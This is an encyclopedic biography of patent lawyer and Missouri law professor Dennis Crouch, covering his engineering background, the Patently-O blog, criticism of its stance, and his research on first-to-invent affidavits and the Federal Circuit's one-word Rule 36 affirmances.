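# Dennis Crouch: patent lawyer, Missouri law professor and founder of Patently-O

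## Engineering, law school and patent practice

Dennis Crouch (born 1975) is an American patent lawyer and law professor who trained as an engineer. In 2004, as a junior lawyer at a Chicago firm, he started Patently-O, the patent law blog for which patent lawyers mainly know him. The New Jersey Intellectual Property Law Association's program *2017 Jefferson Medal Dinner* described the blog as "a mandatory daily read" for many practitioners. Crouch joined the University of Missouri School of Law in 2007. In April 2026 the university's directory listed him as Judge C.A. Leedy Professor of Law.

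### Patents and the people who obtain them

A patent is a government-granted right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. It does not give the owner permission to do those things, so someone who patents a better engine may still infringe an older patent on one of its parts by building it.

A US patent also has no force abroad. "There is no such thing as a world-wide patent," Crouch wrote on Patently-O (2007), in a post on the Supreme Court case *Microsoft v. AT&T*. AT&T owned a US patent on a computer that encodes and compresses recorded speech, and a computer in the United States with Windows installed infringed it. Microsoft sent only a few copies of Windows abroad, and foreign manufacturers duplicated them onto the computers they sold. The Court held, seven to one, that Microsoft owed nothing for those computers, because the statute covers components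 supplied from the United States and the copies installed on them were made abroad.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) examines patent applications and grants patents. Each application contains numbered claims, which define what the patent owner may stop others from doing. An examiner checks the claims against earlier technology and often rejects some of them, and the applicant's representative then argues back or narrows the wording. Drafting the application and arguing for it before the USPTO is called patent prosecution, although no court takes part. After the patent is granted, its owner can sue infringers in the trial courts. Nearly all patent appeals from those courts and the USPTO go to one court, the Federal Circuit.

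In May 2007 Crouch covered a dispute between two moving and storage companies in which an argument made to a patent examiner helped decide a later infringement suit. Pods had a patent on a way of moving a storage container on and off a truck, and it sued its competitor Porta Stor. A jury found infringement. The appeal depended on the meaning of "carrier frame". Claim 1 described a frame with left, right, front and rear elements, while claim 29 specified only "a carrier frame". The Federal Circuit interpreted both claims as requiring four sides and found no infringement. Pods could not rely on the doctrine of equivalents either (the rule that a near match can still infringe), because during prosecution it had answered a rejection by telling the examiner that claim 1 required a rectangular frame. Crouch thought the court had overlooked a plain difference between the two claims. He attributed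 the loss to Pods's use of the word "invention" in that same answer to the examiner.

Patent practitioners need to understand an invention well enough to see which word will hurt the client later. US law lets the USPTO's director require them to show that they are qualified to give applicants valuable service, and under the agency's regulations those qualifications include scientific and technical knowledge as well as legal knowledge. The USPTO's *General Requirements Bulletin for Admission to the Examination for Registration* (2025) lists three ways to meet the scientific and technical requirement. A degree in a listed subject, such as mechanical or aerospace engineering, is enough by itself (Category A). People with other degrees can qualify through coursework, for instance with 24 semester hours of physics at the level that physics majors take (Category B). Others can qualify through practical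 experience, which they generally prove by passing an engineering test (Category C).

The USPTO revises the list from time to time. In August 2026 it added biomedical science to Category A but not artificial intelligence, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Expands Category A Patent Bar Admission Criteria to Include Biomedical Science* (2026). Over three calendar years the office had seen one applicant with a degree in applied AI and none with a degree in AI alone, and it found that the content of such degrees varied considerably between universities. Individual AI courses can already count toward Category B.

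The examination tests patent law and the USPTO's own rules and procedures, not engineering. Candidates answer 100 multiple-choice questions in two three-hour sessions, with the agency's examining manual available on screen. Ten of the questions are being tried out and do not count. Candidates need 63 correct answers out of the other 90 to pass, according to the USPTO's *Registration examination* page in 2026.

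Lawyers call this test the "patent bar", although passing it does not license anyone to practice law. Attorneys and non-attorneys take the same exam, according to Mitchell Hamline School of Law's *Patent Attorneys, Patent Agents, and the United States Patent and Trademark Office's Registration Examination*. Anyone who passes and registers may prosecute patents, as a patent attorney if they also hold a law license and as a patent agent if they do not.

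### Princeton and the senior thesis

Crouch grew up on a farm near Pittsburg, Kansas, and graduated cum laude from Princeton University in 1997 with a Bachelor of Science in Engineering and a certificate in engineering management systems. Some biographies list his subject as mechanical engineering and others as mechanical and aerospace engineering. These probably describe the same degree, because Princeton teaches both programs in one department.

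Crouch wrote his undergraduate senior thesis with a fellow student, Kotaro Akita, under the supervision of Minh Quang Phan. It is usually cited with Akita's name first, under the title "webrisk!: An Autonomous Learning System on the Internet". A later speaker biography from the American Intellectual Property Law Association, *Crouch, Dennis*, treats the thesis as the start of his long involvement with AI. The biography describes it rather differently from the title, as presenting a new model for designing neural networks, which Crouch "termed fractal neural networks", and an early example of using the internet's parallel computing power for machine learning.

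An autonomous learning system, the term used in the thesis's title, is a program that improves from the data it encounters without a person correcting every step. Programs of roughly this kind were an active topic on the web in 1997. *SiteHelper*, a conference paper from that year, cites a catalog of 130 web robots as of February 24. These robots gathered statistics, copied sites or searched for material, and some used machine learning. The title doesn't indicate the thesis's method or what the "risk" was.

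"Fractal neural network" is a description of method. A neural network consists of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is an adjustable constant and f is the fixed function. Training changes the weights and constants little by little to reduce the network's errors.

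A fractal is a shape whose parts resemble the whole. A designer can build a network this way by taking a small block of, say, three connected units, replacing each unit with a copy of the block, and repeating. The network then grows from 3 units to 9 and then to 27, with the same pattern of connections at each scale. If the copies share their weights, the number of separate values to learn grows more slowly than the network. *Neural Networks with Fractal Architecture* (2026) uses the term in about this sense, for a recursive network in which one parameter controls how much the structure branches and how densely it connects. This is current usage, though, and the 1997 design may have been different.

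The other half of AIPLA's description concerns where the computing took place. Training a network means doing much the same arithmetic on a great many examples, and this work is easy to divide among separate computers. Each can take a share of the examples, or try a different version of the network, and send its results to a machine that combines them. In principle the internet offers a very large number of computers for this. The obvious difficulty in 1997 was the connection between them. *SiteHelper* notes that web robots already used considerable bandwidth and could overload networks.

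The two accounts are compatible, since a fractal network could have done the learning in "webrisk!", with machines across the internet sharing the work. But this is a guess from a title and one sentence of biography. The title, co-author and supervisor come from a citation, not from Princeton's own catalog. AIPLA's text is the only source for the fractal design, and it doesn't mention Akita, so it is unclear which student contributed what. The thesis itself would need to be checked for whether the system ever ran on more than one machine and how well it learned. Until then, the claim that the work was novel and early should be attributed to the speaker biography.

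Joint authorship, at least, is no reason to doubt the citation. The department's current rules allow seniors to spend the year on a project alone or in a team, but only individual projects qualify as a senior thesis (Princeton University, 2025). "webrisk!" would be a team project by that standard, though the rules may well have been different in 1997.

### From engineering to law

Four jobs appear in the biographies between Princeton and law school. Crouch was a research fellow at NASA's Glenn Research Center in Ohio, a software developer in the biomedical imaging department of the Mayo Clinic, the large medical center, a technical consultant to manufacturing firms in New England, and a Peace Corps volunteer in Ghana. (The Peace Corps is the US government's overseas volunteer service.)

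None of the biographies dates these jobs. Crouch received his law degree in 2003 and probably began it in 2000, since an American law degree normally takes three years. That leaves about three years after Princeton. A standard Peace Corps term lasts 27 months, including training, so if he served a full one, he had roughly a year for the other three jobs, unless he held some of them as a student. Those jobs were most likely short. The biographies also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because BYU's *Dennis Crouch* and the IP Hall of Fame's *Dennis Crouch* repeat the wording of the NJIPLA program almost exactly. This suggests that all three come from a single text, presumably Crouch's own.

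He studied law at the University of Chicago and again graduated cum laude. According to NJIPLA's program, he was also a Microsoft, Merck and Pfizer scholar there and a member of the Olin program in law and economics. Law and economics, which took shape partly at Chicago, studies legal rules through the incentives they create and the costs they impose. Patents are a natural subject for the field. A patent lets its owner charge more than a competitive market would allow for some years, and the public accepts this in the hope of getting inventions that nobody would otherwise have paid to develop. Whether the public benefits overall depends on how inventors, companies and patent examiners behave, which can be measured.

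Illinois admitted Crouch to practice law in 2003. He registered with the USPTO as a patent agent in February 2004 and as a patent attorney that August. At the time, the USPTO held its registration exam only in April and October, and it sent out the October results in December, so he very likely passed the October 2003 exam. His initial registration as an agent looks odd, because that category is for people without a law license. Perhaps he applied before Illinois admitted him, and the USPTO did not update its register for some months.

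### McDonnell Boehnen Hulbert & Berghoff

By then Crouch had been with McDonnell Boehnen Hulbert & Berghoff (MBHB), a Chicago firm, for some time. When he left in May 2007, he wrote on Patently-O that he had been part of the firm for six years, so he must have arrived in about 2001, midway through law school. He began as a law clerk, became an associate (a salaried lawyer below the rank of partner), and ended as "of counsel", a looser affiliation that suited someone who was by then teaching elsewhere. He wrote that he could have gone to almost any major firm but chose MBHB because he liked the people and its "entrepreneurial spirit", and he admitted that the pay had also attracted him. He started Patently-O while he was an associate there, and later called it in many ways a spin-off of the firm's newsletter, *snippets*.

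Crouch handled technologies well beyond his training in mechanical engineering. NJIPLA lists bearings, lens design, automotive technology, and heating and air-conditioning systems, as well as computer memory and hardware, circuit design, software, networking, and mobile and internet telephony. The USPTO requires practitioners to have technical training, but those who qualify with a degree in one branch of engineering may handle inventions from any other. The biographies refer only to "cases", a term patent lawyers use for both applications and lawsuits, so it is unclear how much of this work was prosecution and how much was litigation.

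The last item on the list, business methods, refers to patents on ways of doing business, usually with a computer. They were in the news while Crouch was in practice. One of his posts from May 2007 concerns Orion IP, a company that had accused dozens of others of infringing its patents on computer-assisted sales. Such patents raise the question of patent eligibility, which is whether a kind of subject matter can be patented at all. Abstract ideas cannot be patented, and it is hard to say when a sales method is more than an abstract idea.

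In *Microsoft v. AT&T*, the Supreme Court reasoned that software in the abstract, apart from any disk or other physical copy, is an idea and so cannot be a "component" of a machine. Crouch asked in brackets beside that passage whether software is ever without a physical embodiment. He wrote that Justice Stevens, the lone dissenter, had "the more sensible view". Stevens found it hard to see how a disk with software on it could be a component when the software, its most important ingredient, was not.

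Crouch taught at Boston University School of Law in the 2006–07 academic year while still of counsel to the firm. He wrote in the farewell post that a year earlier he "had no intention of staying in academia" and the family was just enjoying a stay in Boston. But he had loved teaching and the chance to think harder about the law, and he had accepted an associate professorship at Missouri. He planned to concentrate on teaching and writing for the first few years, though he hoped to keep his hands "a bit dirty as well".

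## Patently-O and how it became influential

Crouch published the first five posts on Patently-O on April 6, 2004, during his first year as an associate at MBHB. By April 10 there were 15. In the blog's archive, six of these are about court cases, five are filed under "Articles and Publications", two are about legislation, one is about the inventor of the answering machine, and one is a disclaimer. One of the cases was *Phillips v. AWH*, a dispute over how to interpret patent claims. The full Federal Circuit later reheard it, and the 2005 decision became a standard authority on the subject.

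Patently-O is short for "patently obvious", according to IP Glossary. The name is a patent lawyer's joke, because nobody can validly patent an invention that would have been obvious to a skilled person in the field.

The subjects soon became more varied. In May Crouch (2004) ran posts titled "Googling by the Court" and "Attorney Accidents" among the case notes. In June he covered disc golf patents, the new computerized patent bar exam, and ten patents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, hoped to "bust". On July 7 he reviewed the blog's first three months. Only members can now read these posts, and other readers see mostly titles.

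### How the blog works

Alan Cohen, who profiled Crouch in May 2006, called him "fairly obsessive about timeliness". Crouch checked the Federal Circuit's website each morning when the court updated it, and noted new cases on the blog at once.

Patently-O's archive page for several weeks of that spring, which begins with *Blogger Defamation Litigation*, includes two short notes Crouch wrote on the day the Federal Circuit decided *Lava Trading v. Sonic Trading*. In the first, he highlighted the majority's remark that judges need to know about the accused product to interpret a claim properly, and connected it with another recent case. In the second, he quoted Judge Mayer's dissent. Mayer objected that the Federal Circuit decides the meaning of claims afresh, which lets the parties argue for one meaning at trial and a different one on appeal.

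Crouch aimed to be complete as well as quick. By June 2017 his articles had discussed every precedential patent appeal since April 2004, according to NJIPLA. (A precedential decision binds later panels of the court.) The pace has continued since then. ooh.directory, a catalog of blogs, counted 289 posts in 2023, with monthly totals ranging from 13 in July to 34 in December. TagTeam (2025), a feed archive at Harvard, logged 25 posts in about a month ending December 18, 2025, roughly one each working day.

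Some of Crouch's posts report statistics, such as the number of patents granted in 2024 and how often the Patent Trial and Appeal Board reverses eligibility rejections. The Board is a tribunal inside the USPTO that hears appeals from examiners' rejections and can also cancel granted patents. Lawyers need counts like these to learn how often an argument succeeds, because a single decision shows only that it can.

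Other posts follow what happens after a major ruling. One covered the first three weeks after *Mayo v. Prometheus*, the Supreme Court's 2012 decision on the patent eligibility of diagnostic methods, and summarized the decisions that had already relied on *Mayo*. PLI, a legal training institute, included the post in its *Top 5 Patent Blog Posts of the Week*.

Patently-O has always had writers besides Crouch. In 2006 Aaron Barkoff, a litigator at MBHB with a doctorate in biochemistry, argued in an editorial that the Orange Book, the Food and Drug Administration's list of patents on approved drugs, should include patents on manufacturing processes or be abolished. Jason Rantanen, a law professor at the University of Iowa, became co-author in 2010. David Hricik of Mercer University later started a section on patent ethics. Guest authors may have a stake in their subject. In 2024 five lawyers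 attacked the Federal Circuit's practice of issuing one-word rulings, which Crouch has also campaigned against, and disclosed that several of them had argued the same point for a client.

Readers can get the blog as a free daily e-mail. The site also has a job board with listings from law firms, companies, government and universities, which gives patent lawyers a reason to visit even when there is little court news. The board had more than 15,000 visitors a month, according to the site in October 2025.

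### A case note from 2006

One of the spring 2006 posts is about *AT&T v. Microsoft*, a dispute over copies of Windows installed abroad. The Supreme Court decided the case a year later. When the post appeared, the Federal Circuit had ruled for AT&T, in July 2005, and Microsoft had asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Court had asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before it, for advice on whether to do so.

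Crouch's post went beyond the Federal Circuit's opinion against Microsoft to cover what had happened since and what might happen next. It set out the two questions in Microsoft's petition: whether software code can be a "component" of a patented invention at all, and whether copies made abroad are "supplied" from the United States. It then gave AT&T's reply that Microsoft had already lost on the same issue in another case, *Eolas*, and had lobbied Congress for patent reform without success. To show what was at stake, Crouch noted that $330 million of the half-billion-dollar verdict in *Eolas* came from exported code.

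The post ended with one-line summaries of five related Federal Circuit decisions and the text of the statute. According to Crouch's summaries, two of the decisions applied the statute to patented methods and a third did not. Someone who had read only one of the opinions might not have known that they conflicted. Crouch also told readers that it was too late to file a brief with the Court, but that the Solicitor General would still take comments from the public.

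Crouch's most useful observation came from a brief in which a software trade group argued that the infringing computers contained only copies made abroad, not the code that Microsoft had sent. He called this "an important distinction", and the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling rested largely on it.

### Readership and honors

In 2008, BusinessWeek called Patently-O the most widely read patent law blog. The description appeared in "Busting a Rogue Blogger", an article that the Digital Media Law Project lists among the coverage of a defamation suit over Patent Troll Tracker, a blog by Rick Frenkel, who had worked for Cisco. Overlawyered reported that Eric Albritton, the lawyer who sued Frenkel and Cisco, also subpoenaed Crouch. The case settled in September 2009 after four days of trial.

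Most of the honors came from the ABA Journal, the magazine of the American Bar Association, which listed Patently-O among the top 100 law blogs each year from 2007 to 2010. In 2008 it also named Patently-O the best blog on a niche area of law. Votes by readers are better evidence of a loyal audience than of influence. In the vote at the end of 2011, the rival blog IPWatchdog (2012) reported that it was leading going into the last day but lost to a late surge of Patently-O readers.

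In 2012 the ABA Journal created a Hall of Fame for blogs that "we can't imagine not making our favorites list each year" (*6th Annual Blawg 100*, 2012). *Introducing Our Inaugural Blawg 100 Hall of Fame* (2012) lists ten blogs from all areas of law, including SCOTUSblog and The Volokh Conspiracy. Patently-O is the only patent blog among them, so NJIPLA understates the honor by calling it a "patent blog" hall of fame. Patently-O's entry quotes Chris Holly, a patent prosecutor in Washington, who read the blog every day to keep up with the field.

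The fullest figures, which NJIPLA gave in June 2017, are over 2,600 articles by Crouch, over 3.7 million visits in the preceding year and over 20,000 e-mail subscribers. That is about 10,000 visits a day, though many must have been repeat visits. In October 2025 the site reported about 25,000 e-mail readers. All these numbers probably come from Crouch, and nobody seems to have audited them.

There is much better evidence that practitioners read Patently-O than that it has changed any decision by a court or the government. NJIPLA mentions "numerous" citations in congressional and administrative testimony, and several studies that ranked Patently-O among the top ten of all blogs on measures such as citations by courts and law reviews. But it doesn't identify the testimony or the studies, or name any court opinion that cites the blog.

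### From free access to paid membership

Patently-O was free to read online in 2017. Crouch introduced paid membership in 2024, after what he described as 20 years of writing the blog. He had probably done so by late September, when he labeled one item "Free Post" (Crouch, 2024), which suggests that some others were not free.

In his announcement on Patently-O, Crouch wrote that the blog cost tens of thousands of dollars a year for hosting, distribution, research tools and other expenses, and that he had paid this himself for the previous few years. He added that he mostly does not represent clients. Law firms can treat a blog as advertising, but Crouch had few services to sell.

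Membership cost $15 a month or $120 a year, and a company could buy ten memberships for $1,080 a year. Law students, judges, judicial clerks, full-time law professors and anyone earning under $75,000 a year could join for free, so most of the cost fell on practicing patent lawyers and their firms. The site claims "thousands" of members but does not say how many pay.

Non-members still get previews, which vary widely in length. They could read only two short paragraphs of *If the Barcode Doesn't Fit* (2024), in which Crouch discussed two disputes between the coffee companies Nespresso and K-fee. The preview of his note on *Allergan v. Sun Pharma*, from the same weeks, included all four of his "key takeaways" on when a patent claim may leave out a feature that the patent describes. Guest posts from that September had no members-only notice.

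The change also affected the archive of about 8,500 posts. All 15 posts from the first week are now closed, including the disclaimer. A reader who follows an old citation may find only a title, a date and some subject tags. This matters most to people outside the profession who want to know how patent lawyers saw a case at the time. LexisNexis and Westlaw, the main legal databases, cataloged the blog in 2017, but they charge for access too.

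### The charge of favoring patent owners

The harshest published criticism of the blog comes from Techrights. Its 2017 article *Patently-O is Still Trying to Derail Patent Reform in the United States* accuses Crouch of using a scholarly appearance to promote "patent extremism", and of being hostile to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board and friendly to patent trolls (an unflattering name for companies that make money by suing over patents rather than selling products). Techrights is a campaigning site that opposes software patents, supports the Board and describes the patent business as a parasite. It still concedes that many people consider Patently-O the best patent blog, and an objective one.

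The passages Techrights quotes are weak evidence for its case. In one, Crouch reports a House Republican proposal to make the USPTO an independent agency and calls it "interesting", which Techrights takes as a sign that he may want it. "Lost profits" is the ordinary legal name for a type of damages, but Techrights objects to the phrase because it presumes that the patent owner was entitled to them. Crouch was reporting a decision that took a $2 million award away from a patent owner.

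Techrights' *As Expected, Dennis Crouch Continues Spreading Myths and Falsehoods* concerns *Oil States*, a Supreme Court case on whether the Board could constitutionally cancel patents. Crouch had praised the patent owner's brief as "very well written" and explained how the patent owner could lose if the Court decided that patents involved "public rights" rather than private property. Techrights dismissed this as "same old nonsense", but in 2018 the Court upheld the Board's power on that ground by seven votes to two. Techrights also emphasized a historical error that Crouch had corrected by noting that the Privy Council, a body of advisers to the British crown, seemingly kept its power to void patents until at least 1902. If anything, this correction helped the Board's side, since it meant that a body other than an ordinary court had long held such a power.

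Crouch's own opinions give the charge more support. In September 2014, a few months after the Supreme Court's *Alice* decision made software much harder to patent, he suggested amending the law so that patent eligibility would extend "to the full extent permitted by the Constitution". Ten years later he wrote that much of the confusion after *Alice* had died down, and that the "bigger issue" was how much harder it had become to get patents and how much easier to invalidate them. He has also criticized the limits on court orders to stop infringement. In a 2024 post on patent damages, *Federal Circuit Grants En Banc Rehearing in EcoFactor v. Google*, he opposed any heavier burden of proof on patent owners who have already won on infringement.

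But he does not always side with patent owners. In the same post, he warns that well-paid damages experts can pass off dubious methods as science, and he calls the judge's power to exclude them crucial. In 2024, he wrote about a lawsuit by Amarin, which sells the heart drug Vascepa, against the generic manufacturer Hikma. Hikma's label left out the use that Amarin's patents still covered, but its press releases called the product a generic version of Vascepa. Crouch wrote that none of Hikma's statements directed anyone to the patented use, and he joked about "conspiracy minded jurists" who might think otherwise. Patently-O's *Is the Federal Circuit facing a Chronic Problem of Inequitable Conduct?* relays a defendant's accusation that a patent owner's lawyers had withheld earlier publications from the USPTO. The post includes links to both sides' briefs and a request for readers' opinions.

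Techrights is right that Crouch generally wants patents to be easier to get and enforce, especially for software. But he says so openly, and the posts Techrights quotes don't show him distorting the law to help patent owners. ESP Wiki's *Patently-O*, a page from the End Software Patents campaign, is less critical. It describes the blog as "not rampantly pro-swpat" (software patents), notes that it has published guest posts against them, and recommends it for its technical quality.

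## Teaching and research at the University of Missouri

Ten years after joining the Missouri law faculty, Crouch was still an associate professor, the rank below full professor. *Wrongly Affirmed Without Opinion* (Crouch, 2017), a draft the law school issued in its own research series, lists him in that position and as co-director of the school's Center for Intellectual Property and Entrepreneurship. By April 2026, the University of Missouri had promoted him to the Leedy professorship.

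The school launched the center in March 2015 with a conference on the intellectual property problems of universities. Dixon (2015), in *MU School of Law to Host Intellectual Property and Entrepreneurship Conference*, wrote that the center would prepare students for a changing legal market. The International Center for Law & Economics' undated biography, *Dennis D. Crouch*, gives him the Leedy title and calls him director of the Missouri center. He probably went from co-director to director after the 2017 draft. The university's April 2026 directory lists no center role for him, although it lists the director of the school's dispute resolution center, so Crouch may no longer be a center director.

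Crouch's courses have included patent law and legal ethics. The two subjects overlap in patent prosecution, where applicants and their lawyers owe the USPTO a duty of candor. A court can refuse to enforce a patent if they deceived the office to get it.

### How often the date of invention mattered

When Crouch started at Missouri, the United States was the only country that gave patent priority to the first person to invent something rather than the first to file an application. Congress had considered switching for decades, but opponents said the American rule protected individual inventors and small companies, who need time to raise money before they file. In *Is Novelty Obsolete?*, Crouch (2009) set out to measure how often applicants used the rule.

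Contests between two inventors of the same thing were very rare; the USPTO declared 55 in fiscal year 2009. But the date of invention could also matter when an applicant had no rival. If an engineer finished an invention in November 2004 and applied for a patent in June 2005, an examiner might reject the application because of an article from January 2005. The engineer could then file a sworn statement, called a Rule 131 affidavit, with evidence that the invention came first, and the article would no longer count. Patent lawyers call this "swearing behind" a reference. An applicant who had not built the invention by the article's date could instead prove that they had conceived it (formed a definite idea of the complete, working invention) and begun working steadily on it before that date. Neither method worked against anything published more than a year before the application.

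The only published figure on how often applicants did this was an estimate of three to five percent, in a 1988 student note by Charles Macedo. Crouch contacted Macedo, by then a patent litigator, but could not trace its source. He therefore took a random sample of more than 21,000 applications filed between 2000 and 2007, and he and his assistants sorted the affidavits by hand. Only 138 applications, or 0.7 percent, included an affidavit that relied on the date of invention.

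Among applications filed by the end of 2005, 129 had such an affidavit, and 20 of these led to patents without another rejection, appeal or request for further examination. Those 20 were 0.12 percent of all the applications in the group. At that rate, a busy patent lawyer who handled 800 applications over a 20-year career could expect slightly less than one such success.

One possible explanation was that examiners mostly relied on documents too old to swear behind. Crouch tested this on about 520,000 patents issued from January 2006 to February 2009. Each cited an average of 23 earlier patent documents, and between 19 and 34 percent of these were recent enough to swear behind, depending on which filing date the applicant could rely on. These figures include every document cited, not only those examiners used to reject claims, and Crouch assumed that the two groups were similar in age.

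He thought a more likely reason was the provisional application, a cheap placeholder that secures a filing date for a year. It cost $220 in 2009, or half that for small applicants, and required no evidence of the date of invention. This part of the research grew out of a June 2008 Patently-O post, in which Crouch reported that 21 percent of patents issued that April and May relied on at least one provisional application. For the article he repeated the count on more than 620,000 patents and got 17 percent. He did not prove that provisionals had displaced affidavits, and 29 percent of the applications with an affidavit also relied on a provisional.

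The results on who used the rule were awkward for its defenders:

| Applicant | Share of applications with an affidavit | Share of patents generally | Success rate in completed cases with an affidavit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US publicly traded companies | 61% | 27% | 78% |
| Individuals | 7% | 8% | 22% |
| Universities | 5% | 2% | 67% |
| Foreign companies | 10% | 47% | 100% |

The last column is less informative than the first two because the sample had only nine applications from individuals, and their 22 percent success rate represents two patents. Large companies clearly used the rule more than their share of patents would suggest, and individuals did not.

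Defenders could also argue that the rule matters rarely but in important cases, and some of Crouch's findings support this. He found affidavits for 2.5 percent of 3,070 litigated patents, about four times the general rate, and for only 0.4 percent of 494 patents whose owners had let them lapse. But he noted that the affidavits might have attracted some of the lawsuits by exposing weaknesses in the patents. The rate for patents on approved drugs was 2.2 percent, not significantly higher than for biotechnology and organic chemistry applications in general.

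Swearing behind a reference was also hard. Crouch found 73 appeals in which the USPTO's appeal board ruled on an attempt, and the board rejected 56 (77 percent). These applicants lacked proof that the invention worked in time, could not account for gaps in their work, or had not obtained every inventor's signature. Appeals overrepresent disputed cases, so the failure rate for all affidavits was probably lower.

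To learn lawyers' views, Crouch ran a survey in the summer of 2009, mainly through Patently-O's website and daily e-mail, and got 1,141 responses. The patent attorneys and agents who responded estimated that 2.7 percent of their cases involved an affidavit, about four times the rate in the files. Part of the gap may come from the survey form, whose two lowest answers were "close to 0%" and 2 percent. Asked what they would do if they could either swear behind a reference or argue that the invention differed from it, 51 percent chose to argue, 31 percent to swear and 18 percent to do both. Those who preferred arguing often feared that a mistake in a sworn statement would bring accusations of deceiving the USPTO. Those who preferred swearing worried that arguments about the invention would later narrow the patent, as happened to Pods. Crouch did not claim that the volunteers who responded were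 representative of the profession.

Fifty-five percent of the attorneys and agents opposed a first-to-file system. Crouch had some sympathy with them and admitted that he had hesitated to write the article because he liked the idea that rights come from inventing. He concluded that the evidence did not show a special benefit to small inventors, but he did not think this settled the matter, because affidavits placed little burden on the USPTO and could rescue an applicant who had filed late. Congress could also end contests between rival inventors and still let applicants swear that they had made their inventions before other people's publications. The America Invents Act of 2011 ended both practices for new applications.

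### Which question to decide first

Crouch also wrote "Operating Efficiently Post-Bilski by Ordering Patent Doctrine Decision-Making" with Robert Merges, a law professor at Berkeley (Rantanen, 2011). In *Bilski v. Kappos* (2010), the Supreme Court had rejected a method of hedging against price changes as an abstract idea, but gave little guidance on how to recognize other abstract ideas.

A patent claim is valid only if the invention is eligible for a patent, new, not obvious and properly described. A court that finds a claim obvious therefore does not need to decide whether it is also abstract. Merges (2012) defends this approach in an essay of his own, arguing that decision-makers should reach eligibility only when they cannot settle a patent's validity without it, to reduce the cost and confusion of deciding eligibility.

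The proposal avoids a vague legal question but often raises a factual one that is expensive to answer. A court needs evidence about earlier technology, and usually expert witnesses, to decide whether an invention was obvious, but a judge can sometimes decide eligibility from the patent alone. After the *Alice* decision in 2014, many trial judges therefore considered eligibility first and dismissed suits before either side had gathered evidence.

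### Affirmance without opinion

A court of appeals normally explains its decisions in a written opinion. Since 1989, the Federal Circuit's Rule 36 has let the court uphold a decision with the single word "AFFIRMED". Howard Markey, the chief judge at the time, said that in such a ruling "it's not necessary to explain, even to the loser, why he lost".

The practice grew after the America Invents Act created new proceedings for challenging patents at the USPTO, which led to many more appeals. In June 2016, Rantanen published counts on Patently-O showing that the court had decided more USPTO appeals by Rule 36 than with an opinion since the start of 2015. Crouch based his 2017 article on those counts and added his own for each judge.

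Other critics had called one-word rulings bad practice. Crouch argued that in appeals from the USPTO they are illegal:

1. The Patent Act provides that, on deciding such an appeal, the Federal Circuit "shall issue to the Director its mandate and opinion". (The mandate is the formal order to the office.) The trademark statute has nearly the same wording.
2. An opinion is a statement of reasons, so the word "AFFIRMED" is a judgment and not an opinion.
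3. "Shall issue" creates a duty to write an opinion, and not merely to send one along if the judges happen to have written it.
4. Congress has the power to impose this duty, since it can make procedural rules for the lower federal courts.
5. A court's own rules must be consistent with acts of Congress. Rule 36 therefore cannot authorize one-word rulings in these appeals.

The argument does not cover appeals from trial courts, because the two statutes concern only the USPTO.

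The Federal Circuit's own decisions make the second step hard to dispute. In *Rates Technology* (2012), a lawyer relied on an earlier decision that the court had affirmed under Rule 36. The court answered that such a ruling endorses none of the trial judge's reasoning, "since there is no opinion". A year later, in *TecSec v. IBM*, the court let a patent owner reargue the meaning of claims, even though the owner had already disputed it in an earlier appeal that ended in a Rule 36 affirmance. The trial judge had given two independent grounds for the original decision, and nobody could tell which one the Federal Circuit had accepted.

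The third step is much easier to dispute. "Its opinion" could mean "its opinion, if it has written one", and Crouch found a precedent for this kind of reading in patent law. Applicants must disclose the best way of carrying out an invention "contemplated by the inventor", and the Federal Circuit excuses inventors who had no best way in mind. Crouch replied that the excuse depends on the words "contemplated by the inventor". The same section requires a written description of the invention without that qualification, and applicants can't avoid this requirement by saying that no description exists. He added that judges must have reasons before they can decide a case, so the statute only requires them to write those reasons down.

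The statute's history supports Crouch's argument less than he suggests. Laws of 1893 and 1929 required the courts that then heard patent appeals to give a written opinion "in every case". Congress dropped the requirement in 1952 and brought back the word "opinion" in 1984, without explaining either change. Crouch reads the 1984 law as confirming the Federal Circuit's existing practice, since the court then wrote opinions in all its cases and adopted Rule 36 only five years later. But Congress did not restore the words "in every case". The federal appellate rules, which Crouch cites to show that a judgment differs from an opinion, also provide that a mandate includes the court's opinion "if any". A defender of Rule 36 could argue that Congress likewise meant the 1984 law to apply to an opinion only if the court writes one.

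Crouch's argument from purpose is stronger. The statute requires the court to send its opinion to the USPTO, where it becomes part of the patent's public file. Companies read these files to find out what a patent covers, and one invention often leads to several related patents with similar claims. A ruling on one of them is useful to people dealing with the others only if it includes the court's reasons.

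The same is true of areas where the law develops by example, such as patent eligibility. In the years after *Alice*, the Federal Circuit used Rule 36 more than fifty times to uphold rulings that a patent was ineligible, and never to uphold a ruling in a patent owner's favor. Someone who read only the published opinions would have overestimated how often patents survived these challenges.

### The case for one-word rulings

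The main defense of Rule 36 is workload. According to the Federal Circuit's internal procedures, unnecessary full opinions delay other decisions and take time from cases that deserve a precedent. The court can use the rule only when an opinion would have no precedential value and the decision below meets one of five conditions, such as having sufficient evidence to support it. All the judges on the panel must agree to use it. The court has said it considers these appeals as carefully as any others. The parties can also get an answer quickly. In one 1993 case, the judges ruled two working days after the hearing.

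Crouch doubted that the court needed the relief. It hears no criminal appeals, and it can speed up an urgent case on request. Judge Jimmie Reyna had reportedly said that by the time the court issues a Rule 36 ruling, it has done 90 percent of the work of an opinion.

He also questioned whether the court used the rule only for easy cases. In an IPWatchdog article, Peter Harter and Gene Quinn had listed a dozen recent rulings that they thought passed over new and important questions, though Crouch called the article one-sided. In his own figures for 2014 to 2016, the judges used the rule at different rates. Only Raymond Chen and Kimberly Moore were more likely than not to take part in a written opinion when deciding a USPTO appeal. If the judges heard broadly similar cases, their habits must have affected which parties got an explanation.

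The practice was also somewhat ironic, because the Federal Circuit demanded reasons from others. In January 2016 Crouch had written on Patently-O about *Cutsforth v. MotivePower*, which the court sent back because the Patent Trial and Appeal Board had not explained why the claims were obvious. He used the case again in the article as an example of this demand.

Crouch accepted that even a very short opinion, such as "affirmed based upon the opinion below", would satisfy the statute, though he did not prefer this solution. Such an opinion would largely answer the complaint about workload, because the Board has already written out its reasons. It would also prevent the confusion in *TecSec*, since readers would know which reasoning the court had adopted. But it would do little for lawyers who want the Federal Circuit's own views on a new question.

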